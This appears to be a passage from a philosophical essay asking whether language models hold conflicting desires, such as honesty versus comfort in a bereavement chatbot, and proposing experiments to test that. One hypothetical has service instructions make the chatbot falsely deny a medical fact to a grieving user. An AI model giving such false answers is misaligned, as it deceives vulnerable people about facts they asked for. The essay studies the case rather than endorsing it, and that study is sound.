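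If so, the bereavement chatbot's hesitation between honesty and kindness may belong to the assistant, much as Hamlet's hesitation belongs to Hamlet rather than to the actor playing him. The comparison is imperfect because the actor has desires of his own, whereas it isn't clear that there is anyone behind the assistant. If a model plays a character consistently, and the character's traits govern what the model does with email or money, the character looks less like a fictional person and more like the agent itself.

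### Conflict in the model or in the prompt

These views imply different results if someone repeated the bereaved man's question under varied conditions. Suppose the chatbot answers "yes" in 60 of 100 trials and "no" in the other 40. The split could reflect indecision, or it could be noise, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The request might also be ambiguous, so that the model sometimes treats it as a medical question and sometimes as a plea for comfort.

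An experimenter could first reword the request by moving the sentence about honesty from the beginning to the end, replacing "father" with "mother", or translating it all into French. If the proportions change greatly, the conflict probably lies in how the model interprets the words. She could also remove the ambiguity by adding, "I want the medical facts, even if they hurt." If the model had only been unsure what the man meant, it should then give the facts. If it still withheld or softened them across many wordings, a tendency to comfort people would be a better explanation. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent when the same comparison appeared in different forms, but GPT-4o's possible denials show how much can depend on the type of question.

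Persistence over time is harder to test fairly. Every new conversation starts from the same parameters, so a model may behave the same way on Monday and Friday simply because nothing in it has changed. A better test would use one long task. Suppose the service's instructions make the chatbot falsely answer "no", and an hour later the service withdraws them. If the model had a tendency towards honesty that was overridden the first time, it might now correct its answer without being asked, much as the man on the train is still hungry after choosing to go home. The experimenter would need to compare this with a conversation in which the chatbot never gave the false answer, since it might volunteer medical facts for an unrelated reason. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* proposes a way to measure how traits develop during an interaction, which could help with such experiments.

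The most informative cases would be those in which no instruction applies. An experimenter could give the model a painful fact with nobody to comfort, then a grieving person with no painful fact to reveal. If the model reports the fact in the first case and offers comfort in the second, each tendency operates without the other, which is the independent evidence that a conflict of desires requires. The experimenter could then combine the two cases and gradually make the fact more important or the person more fragile. Two competing tendencies should make the answers shift gradually, but a model that had learned a single complicated rule from its raters could produce the same shift. Looking inside the model might help distinguish these explanations, if researchers could find separate internal signals for honesty and comfort and change the answer by weakening one of them.

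The published experiments have not isolated two tendencies in one model and shown them competing over the same answer. Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that models face conflicting demands and that different developers' models lean in different ways, and Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence that models' preferences are fairly consistent. The models they tested therefore certainly receive conflicting inputs, and anyone who thinks that stable tendencies can be desires can reasonably hypothesize that these models have conflicting desires too. Someone who agrees with Solms that a goal must bear on a system's survival would reject that hypothesis whatever the tests found. Even a model that passed every test could be a wanton in Frankfurt's sense, inclined both to tell the bereaved man the truth and to comfort him, but not concerned about which inclination produced its reply.
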